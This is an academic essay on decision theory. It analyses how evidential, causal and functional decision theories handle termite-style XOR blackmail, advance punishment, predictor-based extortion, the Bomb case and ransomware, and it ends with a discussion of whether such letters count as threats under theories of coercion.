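The obvious objection to paying is that it comes too late. Neutra tells Evidentia that there is "nothing to be done now" about last week's shocks, so the device's forecast is irrelevant. Likewise, the homeowner's house either has termites or it doesn't, and paying $1,000 won't change that.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out a version of this objection that goes back to Nozick. If the homeowner knew the state of her house, she would refuse whether the news was good or bad, so she should defer to her better-informed self and refuse now. Evidentia's position is even more awkward, because her better-informed self is standing in front of her and begging her not to shoot. When Neutra offers to say what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because she would hold back after hearing either answer, and the device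 would have foreseen that and delivered the twenty shocks.

An EDT homeowner would resist a termite inspection in both dilemmas. If the inspector is due to report before she decides, and an infallible predictor has taken this into account, she would pay up to $999,000 to keep him out under advance punishment. She would pay the same amount, for the same reason, after receiving an XOR letter. Before any letter came, however, she would have welcomed the inspection in XOR blackmail, because it would make her refuse to pay and save her $900 on average, given a 10% chance of termites. Under advance punishment, that refusal would cost her the house. Avoiding the inspection is therefore a sensible policy under advance punishment but a foolish one in XOR blackmail, although her reluctance feels the same to her in both.

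The evidentialist replies to the objection that nearly everyone who pays has a sound house. Someone paying the XOR blackmailer can give the same reply, so it can't explain why the cases should differ. The policy-based reply can, because although a refuser's termites are already there in both cases, only under advance punishment did they come because of how she would choose. If she had been someone who pays, the predictor would have spared her house, whereas the XOR blackmailer would only have refrained from writing to her.

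There is also a more direct reason to distrust the argument that a settled past makes refusal right. Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. You must either raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws of nature, made it certain that you would keep it down:

| | The past makes it certain you keep your arm down | It doesn't |
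|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| You keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, and you can't influence which column you are in. Yet if you are sure that the past determines everything you do, you know that raising your arm loses $1 and keeping it down wins $1, so it would be silly to raise it. Therefore, the fact that an act is better in either case, when the case is already settled, can't be a good reason for every agent to choose it.

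Kment concludes that we should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts our decision doesn't affect. This amounts to EDT for someone who is certain that those facts determine her choice, and to CDT for someone who is certain that they don't. Suppose a homeowner trusts the predictor's accuracy at 99% and thinks termites as likely as not. If she is certain that her choice is determined, paying is worth −$11,000 and refusing −$990,000, so she pays. If she is certain that it isn't, the figures are −$501,000 and −$500,000, so she refuses, even though the payoffs and the predictor's record are the same. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two valuations, so her figures shift gradually with her doubts. But they jump when she goes from being sure that the past makes one act 99.99% likely to being sure that it makes the act certain. In the first case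 they are still −$501,000 and −$500,000, and in the second they are −$11,000 and −$990,000. Kment defends this by pointing out that the relevant conditional probabilities jump too.

Many people will find that jump hard to accept. A determinist who follows the rule would also pay the XOR blackmailer, since for her the rule becomes EDT. Ahmed's bet therefore weakens the objection to paying under advance punishment, but it doesn't give a reason to treat that case differently from the XOR letter.

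### Binding oneself, and predictors who punish payers

A causal decision theorist can agree that paying is the better policy and still refuse to pay. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes deciding from binding. An agent who knows that a forecast is coming should bind herself to the profitable act if she can. When she later takes one box or pays the extortionist, she is carrying out a plan, something like an automaton, and not *deciding* to do so. If she wasn't warned in time to bind herself, she still has a decision to make, and paying would lose her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

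Schwarz doubts that she should have bound herself anyway in case she ever met such a predictor, because other predictors might reward the opposite disposition. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *two* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. The equivalent in the termite case is a vandal who infests the houses of people who would give in to advance punishment.

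Followers of FDT call such cases unfair, while Schwarz sees no difference in fairness from Newcomb's problem. They do differ, at least on Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, under which the outcome of a fair problem depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. The advance punisher forecasts whether she will pay him, while the vandal punishes her for what she would do somewhere else. However, the definition doesn't help someone who is choosing a general disposition without knowing whom she will meet. The 50.05% threshold applies to a known advance punisher and doesn't measure how common advance punishers are compared with vandals.

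### How he knows, and when he acts

Even a CDT agent's choice can depend on how the predictor achieves his accuracy. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a predictor using present technology could create a Newcomb problem by exploiting statistical patterns in people's choices, and that it is rational to take both boxes against him. It also argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box, because the participant might be the simulation.

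Under advance punishment, a homeowner who might be the simulation has a causal reason to pay, because paying could prevent the real infestation. She has no such reason with the XOR letter. If she cares about the real homeowner's money and holds fixed what the other version of herself will do, she should pay the advance punisher if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is simulated.

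Doubts about timing have a similar effect. *When to take one box, when to take two* specifies that participants must get ample time to think after the boxes are irrevocably filled, since earlier deliberation might influence the forecast. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the problem as a game between the agent and the predictor, and finds that the right choice depends on the probability the agent assigns to a given order of moves. A CDT homeowner who suspects that the predictor is waiting to see what she does before acting has a causal reason to pay. At these sums, she does better to pay if she thinks the probability of this is above 0.1%.

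If she is certain that he is waiting for her answer, the case is an ordinary threat. He asks for $1,000 and releases the termites only after she refuses, so refusing causes the damage. As long as he makes the same demand of every homeowner and always carries out the threat, she should pay $1,000 to save $1,000,000 according to EDT, CDT and FDT. His ability to predict matters only if he uses it to choose whom to threaten.

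## Extortion by a predictor that threatens only those it expects to pay

An ordinary extortionist gives everyone the same choice, to pay or suffer the harm. One who can predict people does better by threatening only those who will pay, because he collects the money and never has to carry out a threat. The standard example is Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. When the program starts, it sends her the blackmail letter, and he can't stop it after that. He would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he first predicts how she would respond to the letter. His predictions are perfect, and he runs the program if and only if he expects her to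 pay.

Counterfactual blackmail, the earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, has nearly the same rules, but with the market-crashing virus in place of the program and a demand for $100 million. The virus would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each, and the researcher deploys it only when he is quite sure the agent will pay. This condition doesn't specify whether he threatens everyone who would pay. The later version settles this with "if and only if".

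Soares and Fallenstein also have to make their researcher very risk-averse. Given the sums at stake, someone who cared only about average profit would deploy the virus whenever he thought payment was more than 60% likely. The mechanical blackmailer doesn't need to be risk-averse, because he risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000 and so loses money on average unless he is more than 99.9% sure that his victim will pay.

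### After the threat arrives

When the victim reads the letter, she knows that the program is running, so her payoff table has a single column:

| | The program is running |
|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000 |
| She refuses | −$1,000,000 |

The payoff table for this extortion problem has one column. The tables for XOR blackmail and advance punishment have two, because the agent doesn't know whether she has termites. Newcomb's problem also has two columns, so rescaling the payoffs can't turn this problem into Newcomb's. EDT and CDT agents both pay, because paying stops the program that would carry out the threat and is also better news than refusing.

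An FDT agent refuses, even though she is already holding the letter. She reasons that if her procedure, given the letter, output "pay", the blackmailer would foresee this and run the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it output "refuse", he would foresee that and leave her alone. She prefers the second outcome, although in that case she wouldn't have received the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay for the same reason that she takes one box when both boxes are transparent. But taking one box means leaving behind $1,000 she can see in order to get $1,000,000, while being disposed to refuse a perfect blackmailer means giving up nothing, because no letter comes. If the blackmailer can make mistakes and a letter does come, her policy has failed to protect her and she faces a $1,000,000 loss. Most critics of FDT concentrate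 on that situation.

### Compared with the XOR letter

With perfect predictors and a chance *p* of termites, the victim's losses in the two dilemmas are:

| | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| She has a letter and pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She has a letter and refuses | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average, policy of paying | *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average, policy of refusing | *p* × $1,000,000 | $0 |

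An EDT agent who has received a letter compares the same two figures in both dilemmas. The cost of each policy differs between the dilemmas, but the difference disappears as *p* approaches zero. When termites are very rare, nearly every payer gets an XOR letter and hardly any refuser does, so the letters go to almost the same people the mechanical blackmailer would threaten.

A CDT agent nevertheless refuses the XOR letter, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites, but pays the mechanical blackmailer, because refusing would cause the loss. This causal difference remains however small *p* is, so the two dilemmas never become the same problem for a CDT agent.

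The match between the policies also depends on perfect prediction. If the predictor errs, a refuser loses nothing by ignoring a mistaken XOR letter but loses $1,000,000 by ignoring a mistaken blackmail letter. Errors can also change what an EDT agent does. She refuses a fallible XOR predictor when termites are rare enough, but she pays the mechanical blackmailer however accurate he is.

### How many mistakes the blackmailer can make

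Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake, and suppose that he threatens every payer. With a demand *c* and damage *D*, the average losses are:

Paying: *c*

Refusing: *eD*

Refusing is the better policy when *e* is less than *c*/*D*, which is 0.1% with these sums.

| Share of refusers who get a mistaken threat | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
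| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the chance of error is 0.09%, and an FDT agent refuses to pay even though she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. They add that she would pay if the chance were "0.011%". This appears to be a misprint for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average.

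An FDT agent would therefore pay some blackmailers. If this blackmailer were right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, payers would lose $990 on average and refusers $10,000, so she would pay. She would refuse only if he were right about both groups slightly more than 99.9% of the time. Greater accuracy has the opposite effect with an advance punisher, because he harms the people he expects to refuse. Paying him is the better policy once he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

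Refusing is much easier to defend in counterfactual blackmail, where *c*/*D* is two-thirds, so refusing remains the better policy until mistaken threats reach two-thirds of refusers. Writers on the subject usually discuss the mechanical version, though counterfactual blackmail is the better example for defending refusal.

A blackmailer can also profit while being careless about refusers, provided that there are few of them. Suppose that one person in 100 is a refuser, and that he threatens 5% of refusers by mistake. For every 10,000 people he considers, he collects $9.9 million from 9,900 payers and loses $5 million on five refusers, which leaves him $4.9 million ahead. Refusers lose $50,000 on average, while payers lose $1,000 each, so an FDT agent in that population should pay. Refusing protects her only if the blackmailer has a reason to avoid threatening refusers.

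### Binding oneself in advance

Before the forecast, both EDT and CDT agents would like to be refusers. A binding commitment to refuse would change what the blackmailer predicts, so a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to make one. The commitment is worth up to $1,000 if the predictor is perfect, $100 if it mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers, and nothing if it mistakenly threatens 0.1% or more. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent following CDT would pay, but anyone using CDT to decide what kind of agent to build would build one that refuses.

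*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* asks why a rational agent would pay for such a commitment when she can do the same thing for free. A causal decision theorist will answer that the two differ, because the commitment affects the forecast, while refusing after the letter arrives affects only whether the program publishes.

One remedy is for a CDT agent to choose a policy by its causal effects and then stick to it. He would refuse counterfactual blackmail, because refusing is the best policy from the start. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent who could rewrite his own decision procedure would similarly make himself do, from then on, whatever would have looked best by its causal effects at the time of the rewrite. This protects him from predictors who gather their information after the rewrite, but not from those who already have it.

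Retro blackmail exploits that weakness. The researcher now has the agent's *original* source code. After he acquires it, but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict whether the agent will take it. He does so by working out what a copy running the original code would do. From the agent's point of view, the possible losses are:

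| | The copy installs the patch (no virus) | The copy declines it (virus) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| The agent declines it | $0 | −$100 million |

A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, because its own choice can't causally affect the copy's. If the copy installs the patch, the agent gains nothing by installing it too. If the copy declines, the patch costs the agent an extra $50 million, because a patched agent will refuse to pay after the virus has arrived. So the agent declines, the copy declines for the same reason, and the researcher collects $100 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that is sure the copy will decline would even pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

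An agent that treats its own choice as settling the copy's choice, such as an FDT agent, would install the patch and lose nothing. An EDT agent would probably do so too if the virus message hasn't arrived, because installing the patch is very strong evidence that the copy also installs it. After the message arrives, an unpatched EDT agent would pay.

The patch decision is closer to Newcomb's problem than the blackmail itself is. The forecast divides the table into two columns, the agent can't affect which column it is in, and the choice that does at least as well in both columns leaves the agent poorer. The match isn't exact, because taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is strictly better in each column, while here the two acts tie in one of them.

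A causal decision theorist can insist that declining the patch is correct, on the same grounds as taking both boxes, but can then no longer say that CDT agents will fix the problem themselves given enough warning. The agents would have needed to patch their code before anyone copied it, and an agent whose original code is vulnerable may never have had the chance.

### Once the threat is real

The simplest objection to refusing comes from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) advises refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz can't see how that is relevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

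Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so someone who would refuse to pay could still be blackmailed. Schwarz also stipulates that you are certain nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone.

The $1 demand makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin costs the victim $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when fewer than one refuser in a million is threatened by mistake. An FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who was merely very accurate, so the example counts against FDT only if the blackmailer almost never makes a mistake. With that condition added, the objection is still strong, because the victim can avoid ruin by paying a dollar and nothing she does now can undo the threat.

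Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, but disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count the cases in which they were never threatened. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however people got into them. By that test, selfish CDT agents usually do better than selfish FDT agents, though Schwarz admits having no proof that it is the right test.

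Readers of Schwarz's post have defended FDT in two ways. The first defence is that someone who refuses to pay cannot logically have received a letter if the blackmailer is infallible, and will rarely have received one if he is fallible. Schwarz meant the fallible case, and the rarity of such victims doesn't determine what they should do. The second defence, from a forum user called dxu, is that the story never establishes that "you" are the real victim. You might be the hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering, and your decision determines which one you are. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

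dxu's reply is more persuasive when the blackmailer predicts by running detailed simulations, because then there is someone else in the victim's position who might have the same thoughts. But if he uses a psychological questionnaire, there is no such person. A refuser who gets the letter in that case can be confident that she is real and that he has made a mistake.

Schwarz also objects that FDT evaluates an act by looking at cases in which the agent doesn't perform it. When an FDT agent supposes that her procedure recommends refusing, she supposes a situation in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be a theory about what would happen if the agent performed the act, although parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describe it that way. The problem also casts doubt on their claim that they can adapt James Joyce's representation theorem for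 CDT, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. The problem is milder for the XOR letter, since a refuser with termites does get a letter and refuses to pay.

### An agent with pride

Schwarz agrees that being hard to blackmail has some appeal, and suggests achieving it by changing what the agent wants. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's, and exposing it would hurt them both. If Donald cares only about his reputation and his money, he will pay. If he is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than pay, refusing is the right choice under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz thinks evolution could have favoured such feelings, and that someone designing an agent for a world like ours should build a CDT agent who cares about more than herself.

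This is a plausible account of why real people often resist blackmail. But a proud agent faces a different decision problem, because her payoffs are different. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, she prefers to refuse after the letter has come only if giving in feels worse to her than losing another $999,000.

Pride is also less flexible than FDT. If mistaken threats reach 1% of refusers, an FDT agent pays and loses $1,000 on average, while a proud agent keeps refusing and loses $10,000. She may not regret the loss, since she has kept her pride. Pride doesn't help a CDT agent in retro blackmail unless he already had it when the researcher copied his code. He would decline to acquire it afterward for the same reason he would decline other patches.

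### Good acts and good dispositions

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, generalizes the objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of her situation and of the payoff of each act, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. An agent who refuses to pay after receiving the mechanical blackmail letter violates this principle, because she is certain that refusing will cost her $1,000,000 and that paying will cost $1,000.

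The principle doesn't apply to the XOR letter, because the homeowner doesn't know whether she has termites. It also doesn't apply to advance punishment, for the same reason. FDT recommends refusing in both XOR and mechanical blackmail, but only refusing mechanical blackmail requires her to choose a result she knows to be worse.

MacAskill favours global CDT, which evaluates acts and dispositions separately, each by its effects. It can then be right to pay and also right to be the sort of person who refuses, even though that disposition leads to the wrong act when the letter comes. He compares this to a consequentialist who might do more good by becoming someone who keeps promises without calculating the consequences each time.

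In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers a $100 blackmail and argues that a theory of rational choice is about the act. Everyone can agree that it is better never to have been a person who gives in, but this doesn't show that giving in is irrational once the threat has come. On this view, saying that FDT agents "get more utility" assumes what it is meant to prove, because FDT's critics deny that a useful disposition always produces rational acts.

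This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Before any threat, FDT and global CDT both favour becoming a refuser, at least if the blackmailer hasn't yet gathered his information. In retro blackmail, they disagree again if global CDT evaluates the effects of *acquiring* a disposition now. If it evaluates having had the disposition all along, it can still approve of refusing. MacAskill's critique doesn't consider retro blackmail, so it is unclear which evaluation he would choose.

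FDT's defenders have tried to explain why someone should act on the disposition to refuse even when refusing leaves them worse off. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that the reason is something like cooperating with your past self, who would have wanted you to refuse, and that this reason lies outside decision theory proper. Whether refusing is worth $1,000,000 to you then depends partly on what you owe your past self, which dollar payoffs don't include.

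*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, puts more weight on practice. It argues that people reveal a lot about the rules they follow, sometimes by publishing long posts saying they give in to blackmail, and that employers and drivers as well as blackmailers act on what they learn. It also argues that FDT agents have a general way to commit themselves, unlike CDT and EDT agents. A commenter objects that people mostly can't bind themselves either, since someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. The objection is fair for humans, but it applies equally to global CDT, because a disposition to refuse won't deter a good predictor if the person can reconsider and pay.

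The same post argues that predictors who reward or punish people for following a particular theory should cancel out, because for every predictor who favours CDT there could be another who favours FDT. That would leave only fair problems to judge the theories by. The argument works if we have reason to think the two kinds of predictor are equally likely. MacAskill thinks the best procedure to follow depends on what the world is like, and we can't infer which predictors are actually common from a symmetry among the possible ones.

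The *Opinionated Introduction* describes an older compromise by the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. Under this rule, a hitchhiker who promised to pay her rescuer should keep her promise, because without it she would have died in the desert. But someone who has committed to refusing blackmail and receives a mistaken letter should pay, because keeping her commitment loses her $1,000,000, and without it she would have lost only $1,000. A good predictor can foresee this, so a follower of the rule gets the threats that the commitment was supposed to prevent.

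### How the blackmailer knows

MacAskill's critique also questions whether FDT agents would refuse as often as FDT's supporters suppose. A predictor doesn't need to model anyone's reasoning. If he knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, FDT gives the same advice as CDT. Similarly, a blackmailer might pick his victims from a town where people usually pay. If a resident's own reasoning had no influence on his selection, he would have sent her the letter even if she were going to refuse, so an FDT agent pays.

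Bentham's Bulldog raises a more basic objection, that unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, there is no fact about what he would have forecast if the agent's procedure had given a different output. If that is right, FDT gives no advice at all about mechanical blackmail. Some defenders answer that the agent needs only a practical test. She checks whether what her procedure does with its inputs matches what the predictor's does, after relabelling, and acts on a match only if she can gain by doing so. Where she finds no match, she follows CDT. This gives her a verdict in the standard story, which stipulates that the blackmailer's forecast tracks her response. It doesn't settle cases where the blackmailer knows her moderately well, as most real blackmailers would.

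### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's own counterexample, refusing to pay is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing in it if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

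CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100 and living. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision procedure output "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and you would save $100. The policy of taking Left has the higher expected value as long as you value your life at less than 100 trillion trillion dollars. The case resembles mechanical blackmail, but with a smaller demand, a worse penalty and a predictor that is nearly perfect instead of perfect.

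Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, replies beneath the essay that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across everything that procedure might produce. By that standard, taking Left is the best policy in the Bomb case, because we also count the many occasions when someone who takes Left finds no bomb. He accepts that MacAskill describes the problem to someone who already sees the bomb, but thinks we can count the other possibilities because the description itself refers to them.

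MacAskill had anticipated part of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by your earlier beliefs, you should still choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to choose whichever you turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example and also explains why Bomb is different, since the presence of the bomb depends on your policy and your taste in sandwiches doesn't.

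Another commenter notices that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, and so would you. If you then saw a bomb, the predictor would have made her rare mistake, and you could take Right without changing what she predicted. FDT-style theories also recommend Right in that case, so the story is a counterexample to them only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

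In that case, someone looking at a bomb might wonder whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about what happens to herself, this gives her no reason to take Left, because she would burn if she is real and has nothing to lose either way if she is a simulation. It gives her a reason only if she cares about the real person even when she might not be that person. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about selfish agents and adds that we can stipulate that simulations aren't conscious, in which case she knows she is real.

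### From the bomb to ransomware

In July 2026 one defender of FDT answered the example by recasting it as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to placing the bomb. The company can pay $100 to recover the data, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss. The extortionist predicts how the company will respond to his note and attacks only if he expects it to pay. Once in a trillion trillion times he attacks a company that refuses. According to this defence, that loss results from a policy that protects the company every other time, and such trade-offs are common in game theory.

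To turn Bomb into a ransomware case, the defence has to add that a refusal also harms the extortionist, through wasted effort, bad publicity and police attention. It presents this as the only addition, but the mapping also gives the predictor something to gain, since the extortionist gets the $100 while MacAskill's predictor is dead and collects nothing.

For the agent, the two cases can still match in payoffs, probabilities, causes and subjunctive dependence. They then differ only as games, so FDT, EDT and CDT must each give the same advice about both. An FDT agent takes Left and refuses the ransom, while EDT and CDT agents take Right and pay.

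The additions explain why the extortionist would follow his rule. If he lost nothing by attacking refusers, he would have no reason to spare them, and a policy of refusing would no longer protect anyone. The $1,000,000 that the mechanical blackmailer stands to lose has the same role. In Bomb, we have to accept the predictor's rule without an explanation of this kind.

This makes refusing seem less bizarre, but it also adds considerations that MacAskill deliberately excluded. A real company expects further attacks and has a reputation to protect, so CDT can often recommend refusing as well. Its attackers are also much worse at prediction. If they attacked every payer and mistakenly attacked one refuser in 100, refusing would be the better policy only when the damage was less than 100 times the ransom. Someone can therefore think companies should never pay without agreeing with FDT about the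 bomb.

In the 2017 exchange that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent guessed that game theorists would get the right answer to these problems once someone specified them fully, and suggested that FDT was perhaps a way of doing so. The ransomware story does specify the extortionist's motives. But critics can accept every detail of it, agree that the company should have had a reputation for refusing to pay, and still advise it to pay now that it has lost its data. Game theorists have long argued about whether to keep a commitment that is no longer worth keeping, so describing the case as a game doesn't settle the dispute.

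## Whether a letter without power to harm is a threat

Unlike an extortionist who has written a virus and can withhold it in return for money, the XOR predictor has no harm to withhold. This is presumably why Yudkowsky, in the wiki entry he signs EY, objects that the problem isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. If he is right, the usual reasons for resisting blackmail may not apply to the termite letter, and the homeowner needs other reasons to refuse.

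### A free warning

Yudkowsky also points out that refusers can benefit from the scheme. An infallible predictor sends a refuser the letter only if she has termites, so the letter gives her a "valuable free warning".

The standard story leaves no room for this value, because termites cost her $1,000,000 whatever she does. Suppose instead that a homeowner who learns of them early can save $50,000 of the damage. The chance of termites is 10%, and she first hears about the scheme from the letter itself. If the predictor didn't exist, she would lose $100,000 on average. With him around, a refuser loses only $95,000, because he writes to her whenever she has termites. A payer loses $100,900. She gets a letter only when there is nothing to treat, and when she does have termites he stays silent and she finds out late. (A payer who knew the rule in advance could treat his silence as the warning.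 She would then lose $95,900, which is still less than if he didn't exist.)

The predictor gives an accurate warning only to people who won't pay him, which is unusual for extortion.

Under the wiki's looser wording, the sender doesn't have to write to refusers at all. Yudkowsky suggests that the sender might still write to some refusers who have termites, to seem more credible to EDT agents. This would help because, if the sender wrote only to payers without termites, nobody could point to a recipient who had them, and an EDT agent would have only the sender's word that refusing was a sign of termites.

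### Threats

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives a simplified list of his conditions. Applied to extortion, they say that a man coerces a homeowner into paying if and only if:

- he aims to keep her from refusing;
- he tells her that if she refuses, he will bring about something that makes refusing less desirable to her;
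- she finds this credible;
- she pays, and part of her reason is to make it less likely that he will bring it about.

The XOR predictor wants the recipient to pay, she believes what he writes, and if she follows EDT she pays. But he never says he will cause anything, and she doesn't pay in order to change what he will do. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, a Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, that almost all theorists think coercion has to come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone. The predictor in the termite story is a person, but he only reports the circumstances.

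Nozick's conditions don't require the power to harm to be real. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his essay, notes that a successful bluff coerces its victim even though the bluffer couldn't have carried out the threat. A swindler who owns no termites but convincingly says he will release some is therefore an extortionist. The XOR predictor could become one by letting the homeowner believe that the predictor controlled the termites, but his honesty rules this out.

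Mechanical blackmail meets all the conditions when the victim pays. It doesn't matter that a program does the publishing, because the fuller version in the handout also covers someone who threatens to have the harm done.

Advance punishment fits less well, because the punisher has already acted by the time he writes to the homeowner. On a strict reading of the conditions, he makes a threat only if he announces his rule before he makes his forecast. The natural fix is to replace "if she refuses" with "if he expects her to refuse", and to allow her reason for paying to concern what he has already done. The punisher then counts as threatening her, but the XOR predictor still doesn't, because he wouldn't damage her house whatever he forecast.

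The last condition also makes success part of the definition. Kiener says most theorists agree with Nozick about this, though many would drop the requirement outside debates about consent and blame. The requirement has a strange result under advance punishment, where the homeowner who pays $1,000 has been coerced and the one who refused and lost her house has not. Some writers reserve "coercion" for successful attempts and call the attempt "coercive", which seems better here. The distinction is unnecessary for a perfect selective blackmailer, who never threatens anyone who would refuse.

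### Warnings

If the letter isn't a threat, it might be a warning. In the handout's example, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" This is a threat to shoot if he has a gun, but a warning if he has noticed a rock about to fall.

However, stepping forward would put you under the rock, whereas refusing to pay doesn't put termites in the house. A refuser can infer from the letter that she has termites, but the letter isn't a warning against refusing, though an EDT agent responds as if it were.

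Nozick separates threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons. In his example, employees are about to vote on a union, and their employer announces that he will close the business if they vote for it. If he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing in order to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would prefer to close and says so only to inform them, he is warning them. The case is harder if he really would close but announces it in order to influence the vote. The handout compares him to a teacher who tries to make a lazy student work by telling him that he will fail. Nozick considers this a warning because the teacher isn't failing the student *in order to* make laziness less attractive, though the handout adds that critics may find the distinction unstable.

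The XOR predictor writes to get money, but the fact he reports, like that employer's, doesn't exist for that purpose. He is even further from making a threat because he has no control over that fact, whereas the employer decides whether to close.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's incentives. In a threat, the speaker says that if the other person doesn't comply, he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do". If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling proposes calling the statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, and telling him that you will shoot is a threat.

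By this standard mechanical blackmail is a very pure threat. Publishing would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 and gain him nothing once the victim had refused, so if he had to publish by hand, she could expect him to back down. He might try to convince her by depositing a bond that he forfeits if he doesn't publish, but the bond would have to be larger than $1,000,000, because otherwise he would lose less by forfeiting it than by publishing. The program makes the threat credible by taking the decision away from him. Schelling adds that when the commitment comes before the message, the message is in effect a warning. The letter in mechanical blackmail therefore truthfully warns the victim about a threat that the blackmailer has already made irrevocable.

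It doesn't matter that he stands to lose as much as she does. Schelling argues that a threat need not hurt the victim more than the person making it. If I threaten to blow my brains out all over your new suit unless you give me the last slice of toast, whether you give it to me depends on whether you think I have arranged to have no choice.

Schelling also says that threats work only if the victim moves first or the threatener finds an equivalent, such as making her promise in advance how she will behave. An advance punisher acts before the homeowner does, but his forecast takes the place of her promise because it lets him respond to a choice she hasn't made yet.

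### If the predictor did not exist

People usually decide whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry applies this test to an armed robber. The outcome his victim likes less, keeping her valuables and getting hurt, is worse than the baseline, so he is threatening her. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than usual, so the travel agent is only making an offer.

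Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which is ambiguous. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but is only making a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on Frankfurt, explains that he preferred a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the proposer contributes.

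For predictors, the simplest version is to ask how the victim would have fared if the predictor didn't exist. This is close to a definition that Sanchez considers, in which coercion leaves someone worse off than if the two people had never interacted. The following figures use an infallible predictor, the usual sums, and a 10% natural chance of termites in XOR blackmail:

| Compared with no predictor | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Refusing once she has a letter |
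|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | $900 worse | No difference | No difference |
| Advance punishment | $1,000 worse | $1,000,000 worse | $1,000,000 worse |
| Selective threat | $1,000 worse | No difference | $1,000,000 worse |

(An infallible blackmailer never sends a selective threat to a refuser, so the last figure is for a mistake.)

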